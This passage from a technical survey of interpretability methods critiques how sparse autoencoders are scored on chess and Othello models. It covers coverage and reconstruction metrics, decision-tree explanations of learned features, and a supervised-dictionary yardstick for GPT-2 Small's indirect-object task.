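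Nobody knows what the highest attainable coverage is, either. Karvonen concedes much of Bloom's point about ontology by writing that an SAE could represent the model faithfully and still have a coverage well below 1. If ChessGPT stores combinations of pieces, an SAE with a separate feature for every piece on every square would score higher than one that described the model correctly. Coverage is useful for ranking SAEs, but a coverage of 0.48 does not mean that an SAE has found 48% of what it should.

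Reconstruction is less exposed to this objection because combinations raise its score. But a high score is weak evidence that people can understand the features. A feature that fired only in one familiar opening position would be precise for every piece on the board and would get a label for each. Karvonen notes that the team inspected some of the precise features but did not measure how interpretable they are.

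The scores also apply only to chess and Othello, and SAE designs that score well on these games may not do well on ordinary language models. Comparable rules are harder to write for natural language. For example, Karvonen points out that string matching can't distinguish "lead" the metal from "lead" the verb.

### Later use

The suite is easy to reuse because the team released its code and data. The SAEs, including the set trained on the random-weight model, are also available on a download page called *chess saes*.

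In one later test, the scores barely distinguished SAE designs that performed very differently on a language model. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced SAEs made of nested groups of features, in which the smallest group must reconstruct the activations by itself. On the chess model, these scored about the same as older designs when few features were active, and slightly worse when 150 or more were. However, 150 active features is not very sparse for ChessGPT's layer, which has only 512 activations. The paper's main analysis used Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, where the nested design greatly reduced absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over some of its cases. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the nested design's absorption rate for features about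 a word's first letter as 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a comparable SAE. Absorption may be rare in ChessGPT, or coverage and reconstruction may be poor at detecting it.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, trained new chess models and used the chess functions to score their neurons directly, without an SAE. A standard model had a coverage of 0.36 and a reconstruction of 0.61. Their own design, which sends each input to a few specialised subnetworks with sparse activations, reached 0.43 and 0.84. A more conventional network with specialised subnetworks had almost the same coverage, 0.42, but a reconstruction of only 0.73. Some earlier designs that were supposed to make neurons more interpretable scored below the standard model, and Yang and colleagues concluded that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong evidence. They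 treat the two scores as measures of interpretability in general, but the scores only measure how well neurons match the hand-written functions. A network whose neurons tracked other meaningful things about chess would also get low scores.

In the November 2026 study of rule violations in OthelloGPT, Cao and colleagues scored 516 trained SAEs with the suite. They picked the best SAE of each of eight designs by combining coverage and reconstruction with two measures of how well each SAE reproduced the model's activations and behaviour. To compare the designs fairly, they used the average number of active features in those eight, about 219, as a common target. Five of the eight SAEs in the final comparison came from the 2024 release. The team used them to detect illegal moves from how much feature activations changed between consecutive moves. The best, a gated SAE, had an AUROC of about 0.75,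 compared with 0.68 for the model's raw activations.

Their version of reconstruction differs slightly from the 2024 formula. It pools the squares of all positions into a single F1 score, whereas Karvonen and colleagues compute one score for each board and average them. It also labels a feature only if at least ten positions support the label.

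## How the board-game scores move when the definitions change

Code computes which properties hold in a chess or Othello position, leaving little room to dispute the labels. But Karvonen and colleagues also had to choose which squares to score, what to divide by and where to set thresholds. Some of these choices multiply every sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) score by the same factor, which changes the figures but not the ranking. Others raise scores unevenly, so a different choice could change which SAE scores highest.

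### An Othello ceiling of 0.667

Coverage is an average, so it depends on how many properties are in the denominator. Othello has 128 scored properties, but according to Cao and colleagues, the suite divides by 192 because it also counts a third class, the 64 properties for empty squares, which the scoring ignores. These add nothing to the total, so even an SAE with a perfect feature for every disc would score only 128/192, or 0.667.

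Dividing by 128 instead would raise every Othello coverage score by half. The best SAE would go from 0.52 to 0.78, and the best one on the random-weight model from 0.27 to about 0.4.

The guide to the released code is compatible with this account. In *SAE_BoardGameEval*, Karvonen describes each board as an array of rows, columns and classes. For Othello, empty is a natural third class, and averaging over the whole array would mean dividing by 64 × 3 = 192. But the guide doesn't state the divisor, so the figure rests on what Cao and colleagues report.

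If the ceiling on Othello coverage is 0.667, the original comparison with linear probes was uneven. The paper gives the probes a coverage of 0.99, which is above that ceiling, so the team must have averaged the probe scores differently. With the correction, the gap between the best SAE and the probes shrinks from 0.47 to 0.21.

The ranking of the Othello SAEs stays the same because every score goes up by the same factor. The error also didn't affect how Cao and colleagues chose their SAEs. Before averaging coverage with three other measures, they rescaled each measure so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1, which cancels any constant factor. They left the coverage figures uncorrected so that readers could compare them with those from 2024.

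Comparisons between the two games are less safe, because correcting the scores could widen the gap between them. The best coverage is 0.48 for chess and 0.52 for Othello. Cao and colleagues examined only the Othello code, but if the chess code also has an extra class for empty squares, its divisor is 64 × 13 = 832 instead of 768. Of the 768 chess functions, 64 can never count as true, because pawns can't stand on the first or last rank and the suite ignores pieces on their starting squares. If the code scores these and the 64 empty-square functions as zero, the ceiling for chess is 704/832, or 0.85, and its corrected coverage is 0.57, well below Othello's 0.78.

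### One threshold or many

Coverage could use separate firing thresholds or a shared one, since the paper's formula and text disagree. Separate thresholds can never give a lower score, but they help some SAEs more than others. Here are made-up F1 scores for two SAEs and two properties:

| | Knight on f3, t = 0 | Knight on f3, t = 0.2 | Bishop on g4, t = 0 | Bishop on g4, t = 0.2 | Coverage, separate thresholds | Coverage, shared threshold |
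|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| SAE B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

When each piece has its own threshold, A uses 0 for the knight and 0.2 for the bishop, and it beats B. If both pieces must share one threshold, A does badly on one of them and B wins.

Real features differ in this way, as feature 172 in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* did with its knight and bishop. The effect on the published scores is probably small, since the best shared threshold was usually low. But the gap between two good SAEs can also be small, so anyone comparing a new SAE with the old results has to know which version the code uses.

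Board reconstruction has a similar ambiguity with a more serious consequence. Its formula picks the best threshold separately for every position, which requires comparing each predicted board with the real one. Nobody could therefore use the method to read a board they didn't already know. Karvonen's post describes a more reasonable method, which calculates the score at every threshold and reports the highest.

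Reconstruction scores also depend on whether researchers average over boards, as in the 2024 study, or pool all the squares, as Cao and colleagues do. An Othello board has 9 discs after five moves and 62 after 58, so pooling gives late positions much more weight. Suppose an SAE has an F1 score of 0.9 on the early board and 0.6 on the late one, and predicts about the right number of discs on both. The average of the two scores is 0.75, but the pooled score is about 0.64. Switching from averaging to pooling could therefore move an SAE that is better at crowded boards ahead of one that is better at openings.

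### Pieces that have not moved

Karvonen and colleagues measured the largest effect when they left out chess pieces that were still on their starting squares. They tested this on an SAE trained on ChessGPT's first layer, where linear probes find very little information about the board. Its board reconstruction score was 0.01 without those pieces and 0.52 with them. Counting them would have made an SAE that captured almost nothing about the game in progress seem to recover about half of the board.

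Every chess game starts from the same position, and the suite reads activations at the period after each move number. At the period in "1.", all 32 pieces are therefore on their starting squares. A feature that fires only there has perfect precision for 32 functions and gets a label for each, although it carries no information about how one game differs from another.

A feature that tracks only the move number can still score well several moves into the game. Suppose a feature fires only at the period in "5.", and each of 20 pieces is still on its starting square in at least 95% of games at that point, so the feature gets 20 labels. On a board where those 20 pieces are on their starting squares and the other 12 have moved, the labels are correct for 20 pieces and miss 12. The precision is 1, the recall is 20/32, and the F1 score is 0.77. A transformer receives each character and its position,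 so even the first layer has information about roughly how far the game has gone.

SAEs readily learn features for the format of a transcript. Kutasov and Steinberg sorted the characters in chess transcripts into seven categories, such as periods, piece letters and column letters. They then checked where each feature of one sixth-layer SAE exceeded 20% of its maximum activation. Almost half of the features were tied to a single category. These features track the place within a move rather than the move number, but they show that a large share of an SAE's features can represent notation.

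Excluding unmoved pieces hardly changes the score of a method that accurately recovers the board state. When Karvonen and colleagues excluded both unmoved pieces and empty squares, the linear probe's F1 score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. But the exclusion can change rankings, because with unmoved pieces included, an SAE full of features for the stage of the game could beat one with features for pieces that have moved. The exclusion also means that the suite's scores don't reflect whether an SAE represents some real facts about a game, such as a rook still being on a1 at move 30.

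### What a network with random weights can score

Karvonen and colleagues also broke down the scores for the random-weight copy of ChessGPT by property. Because that copy knows no chess, a high score must come from something easier, such as the format of the transcript or how common the property is. The table compares the best scores on the two networks for nine of the properties:

| Property | Coverage, random weights | Coverage, trained | Reconstruction, random weights | Reconstruction, trained |
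|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move has a queen | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Player to move has both bishops | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Player to move may still castle | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Opponent threatens a given square | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| There is a pin | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Player to move is in check | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
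| Player to move has a fork | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture is available | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.92 |

The coverage of 0.96 for the queen is only slightly above the 0.93 for a network with no knowledge of chess. Karvonen and colleagues attribute such scores to properties that correlate with the move number or with patterns in the notation, such as the special symbol for castling. The queen, the two bishops and the right to castle are also present at the start of every game and can only disappear later, apart from the rare pawn that becomes a new queen or bishop. A feature that fires early in the game will therefore match them well. This is the same leak as with the unmoved pieces, but the team fixed it only for the functions about pieces on squares.

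For the ability to give check, the random-weight network has a coverage of 0.52 but a reconstruction of only 0.03. A high base rate could produce this pattern. If the player to move can give check in 35% of positions, a feature that always fires has an F1 score of 0.52, but its precision of 35% is too low for it to get a label for reconstruction. The trained network's coverage of 0.54 is therefore very weak evidence that any of its features track this property.

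Check and en passant are much better tests, because the random-weight network does badly on both and the trained one does very well. Forks are also informative. The trained network scores only 0.38 on them, but that is far above the random-weight network's 0.07.

An SAE may have a good feature even if it scores only slightly above the random-weight network. For the queen, the largest possible improvement over that network is only 0.07, so the function could hardly distinguish a good SAE from a poor one. It would be reasonable to drop such functions, or at least to report each score next to its random-weight value.

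These easy functions also affect the average for chess strategy. Threatened squares and legal moves account for 128 of the 140 strategy functions. Averaging the best coverage scores over all 140, as the paper describes, gives 0.67 for the trained network and 0.52 for the random one. Giving each of the 14 concepts equal weight gives 0.70 and 0.46. The trained network's score barely changes, but its margin over the random one grows from about 0.15 to 0.24. Equal weighting also has a flaw, because three of the 14 concepts are about castling, which gives castling too much weight.

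A low random-weight score rules out shortcuts that rely on cues surviving in an untrained network, but not those that a network learns in training. Check has the widest coverage margin of any property, at 0.87, yet Kutasov and Steinberg found that its features depend on the plus sign in the transcript. The suite reads activations at the next period, a few characters after the sign. A trained network can learn to carry information about the sign forward to that point, while a random one probably mixes it with the rest of the input.

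### Two sets of figures for the chess board

Karvonen and colleagues report two different results for the chess functions about pieces on squares. Their main comparison gives the best SAEs a coverage of 0.48 and a reconstruction of 0.85, while their breakdown by property gives 0.41 and 0.67. Both results are for SAEs trained on ChessGPT's sixth layer. The paper's October 2024 revision doesn't explain the difference.

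A different divisor probably doesn't explain the gap between 0.48 and 0.41, because the other scores are the same in both places. The linear probe scores 0.98, and the SAEs on the random-weight model score 0.11 and 0.01. A divisor large enough to turn 0.48 into 0.41 would also have turned 0.11 into 0.09. It seems more likely that the two results come from different sets of trained SAEs, though this is a guess. Karvonen released the data behind the paper's graphs with the code, so someone could check.

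The best SAE is 0.13 below the probe if its reconstruction score is 0.85, but 0.31 below if the score is 0.67, which makes the claim that SAEs recover most of the chess board look much weaker. The choice of definition can also reverse the comparison with Yang and colleagues' network of specialised subnetworks, which scored 0.43 and 0.84 without an SAE. Those scores are slightly worse than 0.48 and 0.85 but better than 0.41 and 0.67. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues trained their own chess models.

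Any "best" score depends on which SAEs were compared, and in particular on how many features they use at once. When Cao and colleagues trained eight designs with their default settings, the average number of active features ranged from about 33 to 1,808, so ranking those SAEs would have mixed the effects of design and sparsity. They avoided this by setting a common target, and the SAEs in the final comparison have between 184 and 260 active features. That is still a narrow range, and another design might do best with 50.

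### The games used for scoring

The last choice is which games to score. Cao and colleagues used a file of 990,623 random Othello games that Karvonen had released, and found two problems with it.

Researchers often repeat a measurement with a new random seed to find out how much the result depends on the particular games. However, the usual way of reading the file of games doesn't shuffle all of it. The program keeps 10,000 games in memory, picks one at random and replaces it with the next game from the file, so a sample of 2,000 games comes from only the first 12,000. A new seed changes about 80% of the sample, but the replacements come from the same small part of the file. Cao and colleagues warn that this does not count as a replication. When they need two sets with no games in common, they compare the move lists and remove exact matches.

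Agreement between seeds could therefore make a score look more certain than it is. Small differences between SAEs need a stricter test. Besides repeating runs, Chanin checked whether SAEBench's measures could distinguish SAEs from different stages of training. Two of them, targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, did so poorly at their standard settings that Chanin advised against using them to evaluate SAEs. The board-game paper gives its best scores without error ranges, so readers can't tell how large a difference between two SAEs must be to be meaningful.

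The other problem is a missing block of games. Othello's four opening moves are equivalent because the board is symmetrical, so random play should produce each 25% of the time, but only 10.78% of the games in the file start with e6. Someone had sorted the games by move and cut the file off at 45 megabytes, which removed only games that start with e6. If the other three openings are complete and equally common, nearly two-thirds of the e6 games are missing.

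All SAEs are scored on the same games, so much of the effect on their total scores should be shared. Results for individual squares are more likely to be distorted. Mirror-image squares should be equally easy for the model, but in this file one of them may hold a given kind of disc more often, and F1 scores rise with the base rate. A map of which squares an SAE represents well could then be lopsided for reasons unrelated to the model. An SAE whose best features cover the squares that e6 games tend to fill could also lose a close ranking.

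The two problems might make each other worse. Cao and colleagues give the share of e6 games for the whole file, not for the part at the beginning that researchers read. If the games are still sorted there, the first 12,000 would nearly all begin with the same few moves, and the scores would cover a much narrower set of positions than random play produces.

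## Explaining learned features with about 700 hand-written descriptors

To compute the board-game scores, researchers start from a property, such as a knight on f3, and look for a learned feature that matches it. They can also start from a learned feature and search for a combination of simple properties that predicts when it fires. People write these properties, or descriptors, by hand, and a program combines them into rules. In 2026 Zhang used about 700 descriptors to look for rules for some 12,600 features of an Othello model. Near-perfect rules were common in the first layer and rare in the last, possibly because late features are complex or because the list lacked the descriptors needed to explain them.

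### Searching a fixed list of concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020) ran an early version of this search in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They studied an image-recognition network using pictures in which people had marked 1,105 concepts, such as water or the colour blue. A program joined up to ten concepts with AND, OR and NOT to find the formula that best matched each neuron. They scored each match by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the neuron fires and the formula holds, divided by the area where at least one is true.

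The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", but the longer formula showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. The scores were still low, since an IoU of 0.099 corresponds to an F1 of only 0.18.

Another neuron got the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". It seemed to detect vertical rails, which were not on the list. Mu and Andreas give three possible reasons for the behaviour their formulas left unexplained: noisy activations, mistakes by the neuron, and concepts missing from the list. The search is a fourth possible reason, because at each step their program extends only the ten best formulas so far. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this shortcut can miss the best formula.

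### Decision trees for OthelloGPT's neurons

Singh and colleagues applied the idea to the original OthelloGPT in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They used decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes/no tests, and limited each tree to four tests in a row. Their 320 descriptors covered whether each square was empty, own or enemy, where the latest move was played, and which discs it had flipped. Each path through a tree is a list of conditions joined by AND. The neuron's rule consists of the paths that end in high activation, joined by OR.

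The trees predicted how strongly a neuron would activate. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, they explained more than 70% of the variance (R² above 0.7). Layers are numbered from 0 in this work and in Zhang's, so layer 5 is the sixth of OthelloGPT's eight.

Singh and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons as the rules suggest. They picked a pattern of discs that makes a move legal and switched off the neurons whose rules matched it. Outside the central 4×4 block, the model's probability for the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. In control positions, where a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in 0.76% of cases. The rules therefore identify neurons with a specific effect. However, the model usually still predicted the move, so it must have other ways of computing it.

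### A bigger vocabulary for a smaller board

Zhang trained a six-layer model on 5.7 million random games of 6×6 Othello, and 99.62% of its top predictions were legal moves. Zhang then looked for rules for learned features instead of neurons. The features came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the output of each layer and from transcoders.

Each layer of a transformer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position in the sequence separately. A transcoder is a wider network that learns to imitate the MLP with only a few active features at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe the training target as the only difference from an SAE. For an input x, the two minimise

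SAE: ‖x − SAE(x)‖² + sparsity penalty

Transcoder: ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + sparsity penalty

An SAE's features describe the information present at one point in the model, while a transcoder's features describe what the MLP does with that information. Zhang replaced the squared error with the whole model's error in predicting the next move. With any one of the 12 trained networks in place, at least 99.29% of the model's top predictions were still legal moves.

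Zhang concludes that a feature without a good rule must reflect the model's own representation rather than poor training. This conclusion is too strong because, as Makelov and colleagues pointed out, accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee interpretable features.

The roughly 700 descriptors are all yes/no properties. Those with a clear count are:

| Descriptors | Number |
|---|---|
| Black or white disc on each square | 72 |
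| Own or enemy disc on each square | 72 |
| Squares flipped by the latest move | 36 |
| Square of the latest move | 36 |
| Squares of the six moves before it | 216 |

The other 270 or so include whether a square has been played, the directions of flips, the stage of the game, the number of discs, the state of corners and edges, and the number and spread of legal moves across the board. Zhang left out anything about strategy because the model was trained only on random play.

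For each feature, Zhang fitted decision trees up to ten tests deep and kept the shallowest one with an F1 score of at least 0.99 on validation data, or the best one if none reached that score. Features scoring above 0.99 counted as highly interpretable, those from 0.95 to 0.99 as interpretable, those from 0.90 to 0.95 as partially interpretable, and the rest as not interpretable.

### Two rules

One of the simplest rules describes an SAE feature in layer 0 that fires when nobody has played on square 8 (the squares are numbered from 0 to 35). The rule's F1 is 1.000. In the game that Zhang traces, the feature is active from the start and switches off at the third move, which is on square 8. Zhang calls it a sequence tracker, but it could equally be an empty-square detector, since the score would be the same for both.

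A transcoder feature in layer 1 has the rule "at least 28 discs on the board and fewer than three legal moves", with an F1 of 0.959. The feature detects the end of the game, and its activation grows from 0.9 at move 27 to 11.0 at move 32. The rule doesn't capture this growth because the tree predicts only whether the feature fires.

For that reason, Zhang's scores aren't directly comparable with the R² values for OthelloGPT's neurons. Zhang argues that the neurons scored lower because each one mixes several meanings, which sparse features separate. This may be true, but Zhang's trees also had an easier target, used more than twice as many descriptors, and could apply up to ten tests instead of four.

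Zhang also tested whether features affect the model's predictions. In one experiment, Zhang swapped the activations of two layer 0 features, "the latest move is 32" and "the latest move is 18". The model's probability for square 17, which would be legal only after move 18, rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. The effect is large and specific, but all six experiments of this kind used the same game.

### The decline across layers

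The share of features with near-perfect rules falls at every layer. At the lower threshold of 0.90, however, the pattern is different:

| Layer | Transcoder, F1 above 0.99 | Transcoder, F1 above 0.90 | SAE, F1 above 0.99 | SAE, F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 84.9% | 35.8% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 75.7% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 67.5% | 20.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 48.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |
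| 4 | 4.1% | 57.6% | 10.2% | 59.1% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 70.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |

At 0.90, the transcoders recover after layer 3 and do better in layer 5 than in layer 2. The SAEs improve until layer 2 and get clearly worse only in layer 5. These columns alone would not suggest that features become steadily harder to explain.

Zhang adds that most of the layer 5 transcoder features with an F1 above 0.90 need trees too deep and complicated for people to really understand. A tree with ten tests in a row can have up to 1,024 paths, so a high F1 doesn't guarantee a readable rule.

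Duplicates affect the shares too. One transcoder feature in layer 2 detects a nearly full board with an F1 of 0.993, and Zhang found 29 copies of it. If the copies score equally well, they and the original make up 30 of the 67 features above 0.99 in that layer, and counting all 30 as one feature would lower the layer's share from 10.4% to about 6%.

The share in the last layer stays low even when features the model can do without are excluded. Zhang removed the least active transcoder features until legal-move accuracy began to fall. Of the 800 that remained in layer 5, only 2 had an F1 above 0.99, compared with 150 of 291 in layer 0.

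### Rare features on balanced data

Most of these features fire on only a few percent of positions. For each one, Zhang drew a balanced sample, with as many positions where the feature fires as where it doesn't. This helps fit a tree, which could otherwise be right nearly all the time by always predicting "off". But it inflates F1 if the validation data are also balanced.

Suppose a rule matches 99% of the positions where a feature fires and 1% of the positions where it doesn't. On 100 positions of each kind, it gets 99 hits and one false alarm, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.99. Now take 10,000 ordinary positions, with the feature firing in 100 of them. The rule still gets 99 hits, but it also gets 99 false alarms from the other 9,900 positions. For the same rule and feature, precision drops to 0.50 and F1 to 0.66.

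Zhang describes only the one sampling step and doesn't mention validation at natural rates, so the published scores are probably for balanced data. Average firing rates can be calculated from the thesis, which gives the average number of active features in each layer. An average transcoder feature fires on about 2.5% of positions in layer 0, 1.3% in layer 1 and 7.2% in layer 5. At those rates, the rule in the example would have an F1 of 0.83, 0.71 and 0.93. Ordinary data would therefore lower the scores of early layers more than the scores of the last layer, which could make the decline less steep.

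The simplest rules are probably accurate. A feature for "square 8 is empty" fires in a large share of positions, and its rule may well be exact. For rare features, even a perfect score on a balanced sample is weak evidence of a rule's accuracy. A rule that makes no false alarms on 1,000 negative examples could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.3% (with 95% confidence). For a feature that fires on 1% of positions, that rate would give an F1 of about 0.87.

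Zhang required only three positive and three negative examples per feature, so some features had very few of either. The 700 descriptors and their negations allow nearly a million two-condition rules, and one of these could easily fit so few examples by chance.

Sampling causes similar problems for other scores. When Oikarinen and colleagues added false labels to uniformly sampled inputs, the correlation between activations and labels fell for 99.9% of neurons, as it should. When half of the sample came from the inputs that activated the neuron most strongly, the correlation fell for only 60% of them.

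### The random-forest comparison

A low F1 could mean that a single tree is too weak to express the rule. To check this, Zhang also fitted random forests, each combining the predictions of 100 trees, to the same descriptors. If the forest succeeds where the tree fails, the descriptors were good enough and the single tree was too weak. If both fail, Zhang blames the descriptors and calls the feature "Feature Insufficient".

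| Result, with 0.90 as the passing F1 | Transcoders | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Tree and forest both pass | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Only the forest passes | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Neither passes | 13.1% | 20.0% |

In the remaining 2–3%, only the single tree passes. Zhang concludes that better descriptors would help more than a stronger classifier.

In this comparison, a single tree passes for at least 70.3% of SAE features, but the layer-by-layer results add up to only 49.8%, even though they use the same threshold, the same descriptors and nearly the same features. Zhang doesn't explain the gap. Since the single-tree result differs by 20 percentage points within one study, the share of features with insufficient descriptors could also be quite inaccurate.

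Some individual classifications depend on very few examples. Zhang reports one feature with 30 positive examples, on which the tree scored 1.000 and the forest 0.929. As few as two errors could produce the forest's score.

The comparison also can't separate missing descriptors from a weak classifier as cleanly as Zhang suggests. The descriptors for own and enemy discs determine the whole board, and the board determines which moves are legal. The list therefore contains enough information to work out any fact about the current position, but it may lack a short way to express that fact.

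A move to an empty corner, for example, is legal if any of the three five-square lines leading away from the corner starts with one to four enemy discs followed by one of the player's own. That gives 12 possible patterns. If enemy discs fill all 15 squares, the move is illegal, but a tree that tests single squares must check at least 12 of them to rule out every pattern. Zhang's trees and every tree in the forest stop at ten tests. With a descriptor for "this corner is a legal move", a tree would need only one test.

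### Complex features or missing words

Descriptors of legal moves are the obvious candidates for what is missing, because the model's task is to predict legal moves. Zhang suggests that layers 3 to 5 compute which moves are legal and that this makes their features hard to break down. But Zhang's legal-move descriptors are only summaries, and none of them covers whether a particular square is legal.

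Late units in the original OthelloGPT look simple when described in suitable terms. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) defined 1,036 "board patterns", each a line of enemy discs that ends in one of the player's own discs and makes a certain move legal. They found 610 neurons in the second half of the network that fire almost exactly when any one of a group of these patterns is present, with F1 scores above 0.99 across 60,000 board states. Lin and colleagues had some freedom in matching the groups to the neurons, but chance would rarely produce such high scores on so many positions. Cao and colleagues also found that linear probes can separate legal from illegal moves after layer 5, so the model stores legality in a simple form.

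The decision trees for OthelloGPT's neurons show the opposite trend to Zhang's. Singh and colleagues found the most rule-like neurons in layers 5 and 6, near the end of the network. The different descriptors may partly explain this. Zhang's list has 216 descriptors for earlier moves, which should suit early layers that are still computing the board from the move list, while Singh and colleagues described only the latest move and the resulting board. However, the models, board sizes and units also differ, so the comparison can't show how much the descriptors matter.

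Researchers have mistaken a poor vocabulary for complexity in OthelloGPT before. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recounts how black/white labels made the model's linear representation of the board look nonlinear. Missing descriptors probably account for at least part of the decline in Zhang's scores too. Whether a feature is complex depends on the vocabulary, since "this corner is a legal move" is either one descriptor or a formula with 12 alternatives. Adding 36 descriptors, one for each square stating whether a move there is legal, and fitting the trees again would test this directly. If the late layers still scored badly on ordinary, unbalanced positions, the case for complex features would be much stronger.

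### Adding words to the list

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) made it easy to add missing concepts for image models. A person types a concept's name, and a segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to one of the named concepts, finds it in the images. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but the original list lacked that concept, and the best formula was a string of near-synonyms for "brand", with an IoU of 0.093. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the program found a formula that included them and had a higher IoU.

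The person changes only the list, and the program ignores a new concept if it fits worse than the old ones. This is a useful safeguard, but a longer list also gives the program more chances to find a good match by luck. A formula improved this way needs testing on images not used in the search.

Researchers have similar freedom in choosing the threshold at which a feature counts as firing. *XNNTab* (2025) describes how to search for rules that explain the learned features in a network for tabular data. No single threshold gave a rule for every feature, so the method tries several and keeps the one that gives rules for the most features. This makes the number of explained features look as high as possible, while features without a rule still contribute to the network's predictions.

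Searching over a fixed list saves a lot of work. Zhang wrote one list for 12,638 features, and simple loops over the Othello squares can generate more than half of it. But someone who knows the game still has to choose the families of descriptors. Zhang expects that domains without explicit, limited rules may need a fundamentally different approach.

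## Choosing the variables of a sentence task, and automating part of the choice

Researchers can write exact feature functions for sentences they generate themselves, even though ordinary language has no rulebook like Othello's. When a program fills names into a fixed sentence frame, the correct label for every sentence is known. Makelov and colleagues used three properties of such sentences to build a yardstick for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They took the properties from an earlier, detailed study of one small model. In the first version of their paper, from May 2024, SAEs fell well short of the yardstick. In the 2025 version, newer SAE designs came close to it, but only under favourable conditions. Later work has automated other steps of the method, but people still choose the properties.

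### Two names and their order

A language model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Makelov and colleagues describe each sentence with three attributes, which are variables that they believe the task depends on:

- the indirect object, the name that appears once (Mary)
- the subject, the name that appears twice (John)
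- the order, meaning which of the two names comes first

Each value of an attribute gives one feature function, such as "the indirect object is Mary". With 216 names, there are 216 + 216 + 2 = 434 feature functions.

The attributes come from a 2022 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues, who traced how GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, does the task. They identified 26 attention heads that take part. Some heads detect which name is repeated and where it first appeared. Others pass on a signal to ignore that name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Each attribute therefore matches something the model seems to compute.

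GPT-2 Small completes about 91% of the test sentences correctly. Makelov and colleagues mostly measure its performance by the logit difference, the log-probability of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. The difference averages 3.3, which makes the correct name about 27 times as likely as the repeated one. This measure can detect effects too small to change the model's answer.

### A dictionary made from labels

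The next step is to find out how the model's activations represent each attribute. For a given location in the model, let a(p) be the activation on sentence p. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that property, minus the average over all sentences:

u(IO = Mary) = E[a(p) | IO(p) = Mary] − E[a(p)]

The vectors for the other values are computed the same way, from 20,000 sentences. Together they form a supervised dictionary, which approximates any activation as a sum:

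â(p) = E[a(p)] + u(IO) + u(S) + u(order)

Suppose that activations have only two numbers and their overall average is (2, 1). If the average for sentences with Mary as the indirect object is (5, 1), the vector for Mary is (3, 0). If the average for Alice is (2, 5), the vector for Alice is (0, 4). To make the model treat Alice as the indirect object, a researcher subtracts (3, 0) from the activation and adds (0, 4).

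If the activations contain no linear information about an attribute, its vectors shrink towards zero as the number of sentences grows, so including it does little harm. Redundant attributes are a problem. For example, the vector for Mary already includes whatever Mary shares with other female names, so adding a gender attribute would count that part twice. Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors jointly by least squares when attributes are not independent.

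### Three tests

An SAE also writes an activation as a sum of features, so it can take the same tests as the supervised dictionary.

The reconstruction test replaces the activations at one stage of the task with their reconstruction and measures how much of the logit difference remains. A second version removes the reconstruction and checks whether performance falls as far as it does when every sentence gets the average activation. The supervised dictionary did well on both tests, as did standard SAEs trained only on the task's sentences, but SAEs trained on general web text did not.

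The control test changes one attribute inside the model and compares the resulting prediction with a reference. The reference is the model's prediction when it receives the real activations from a sentence with the new value. In the 2024 version, supervised edits matched the reference more than 80% of the time, excluding edits to the subject. For an SAE, a search picks features to remove and add, regardless of what they mean, to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the sentence with the new value. The smallest useful edit removes one feature and adds one, as a supervised edit does. Makelov and colleagues also measure how much of the activation an edit replaces, because replacing all of it would always match the reference.

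In 2024, standard SAEs trained on the task's sentences could change the order but could only slightly change the indirect object, even with six features. SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more features to have a noticeable effect. They did no better than SAEs trained on the task whose feature directions were frozen at random values.

The 2025 version added two newer designs, gated SAEs and top-k SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features. Both were competitive with the supervised dictionary. But Makelov and colleagues trained these SAEs on the task's sentences and set k to three to match the number of attributes, which someone exploring an unfamiliar model would not know.

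The main comparison also leaves out edits to the subject, which are hard to score. If the subject changes from John to Mike, the correct answer is still Mary, so an unedited model often matches the reference. The favourable verdict therefore applies only to the indirect object and the order.

The interpretability test compares each learned feature with a list of possible descriptions and picks the one with the highest F1 score. Many features scored above 0.8, so their precision and recall are both at least 0.67. The supervised dictionary scores 1 by definition, since its features come from the labels.

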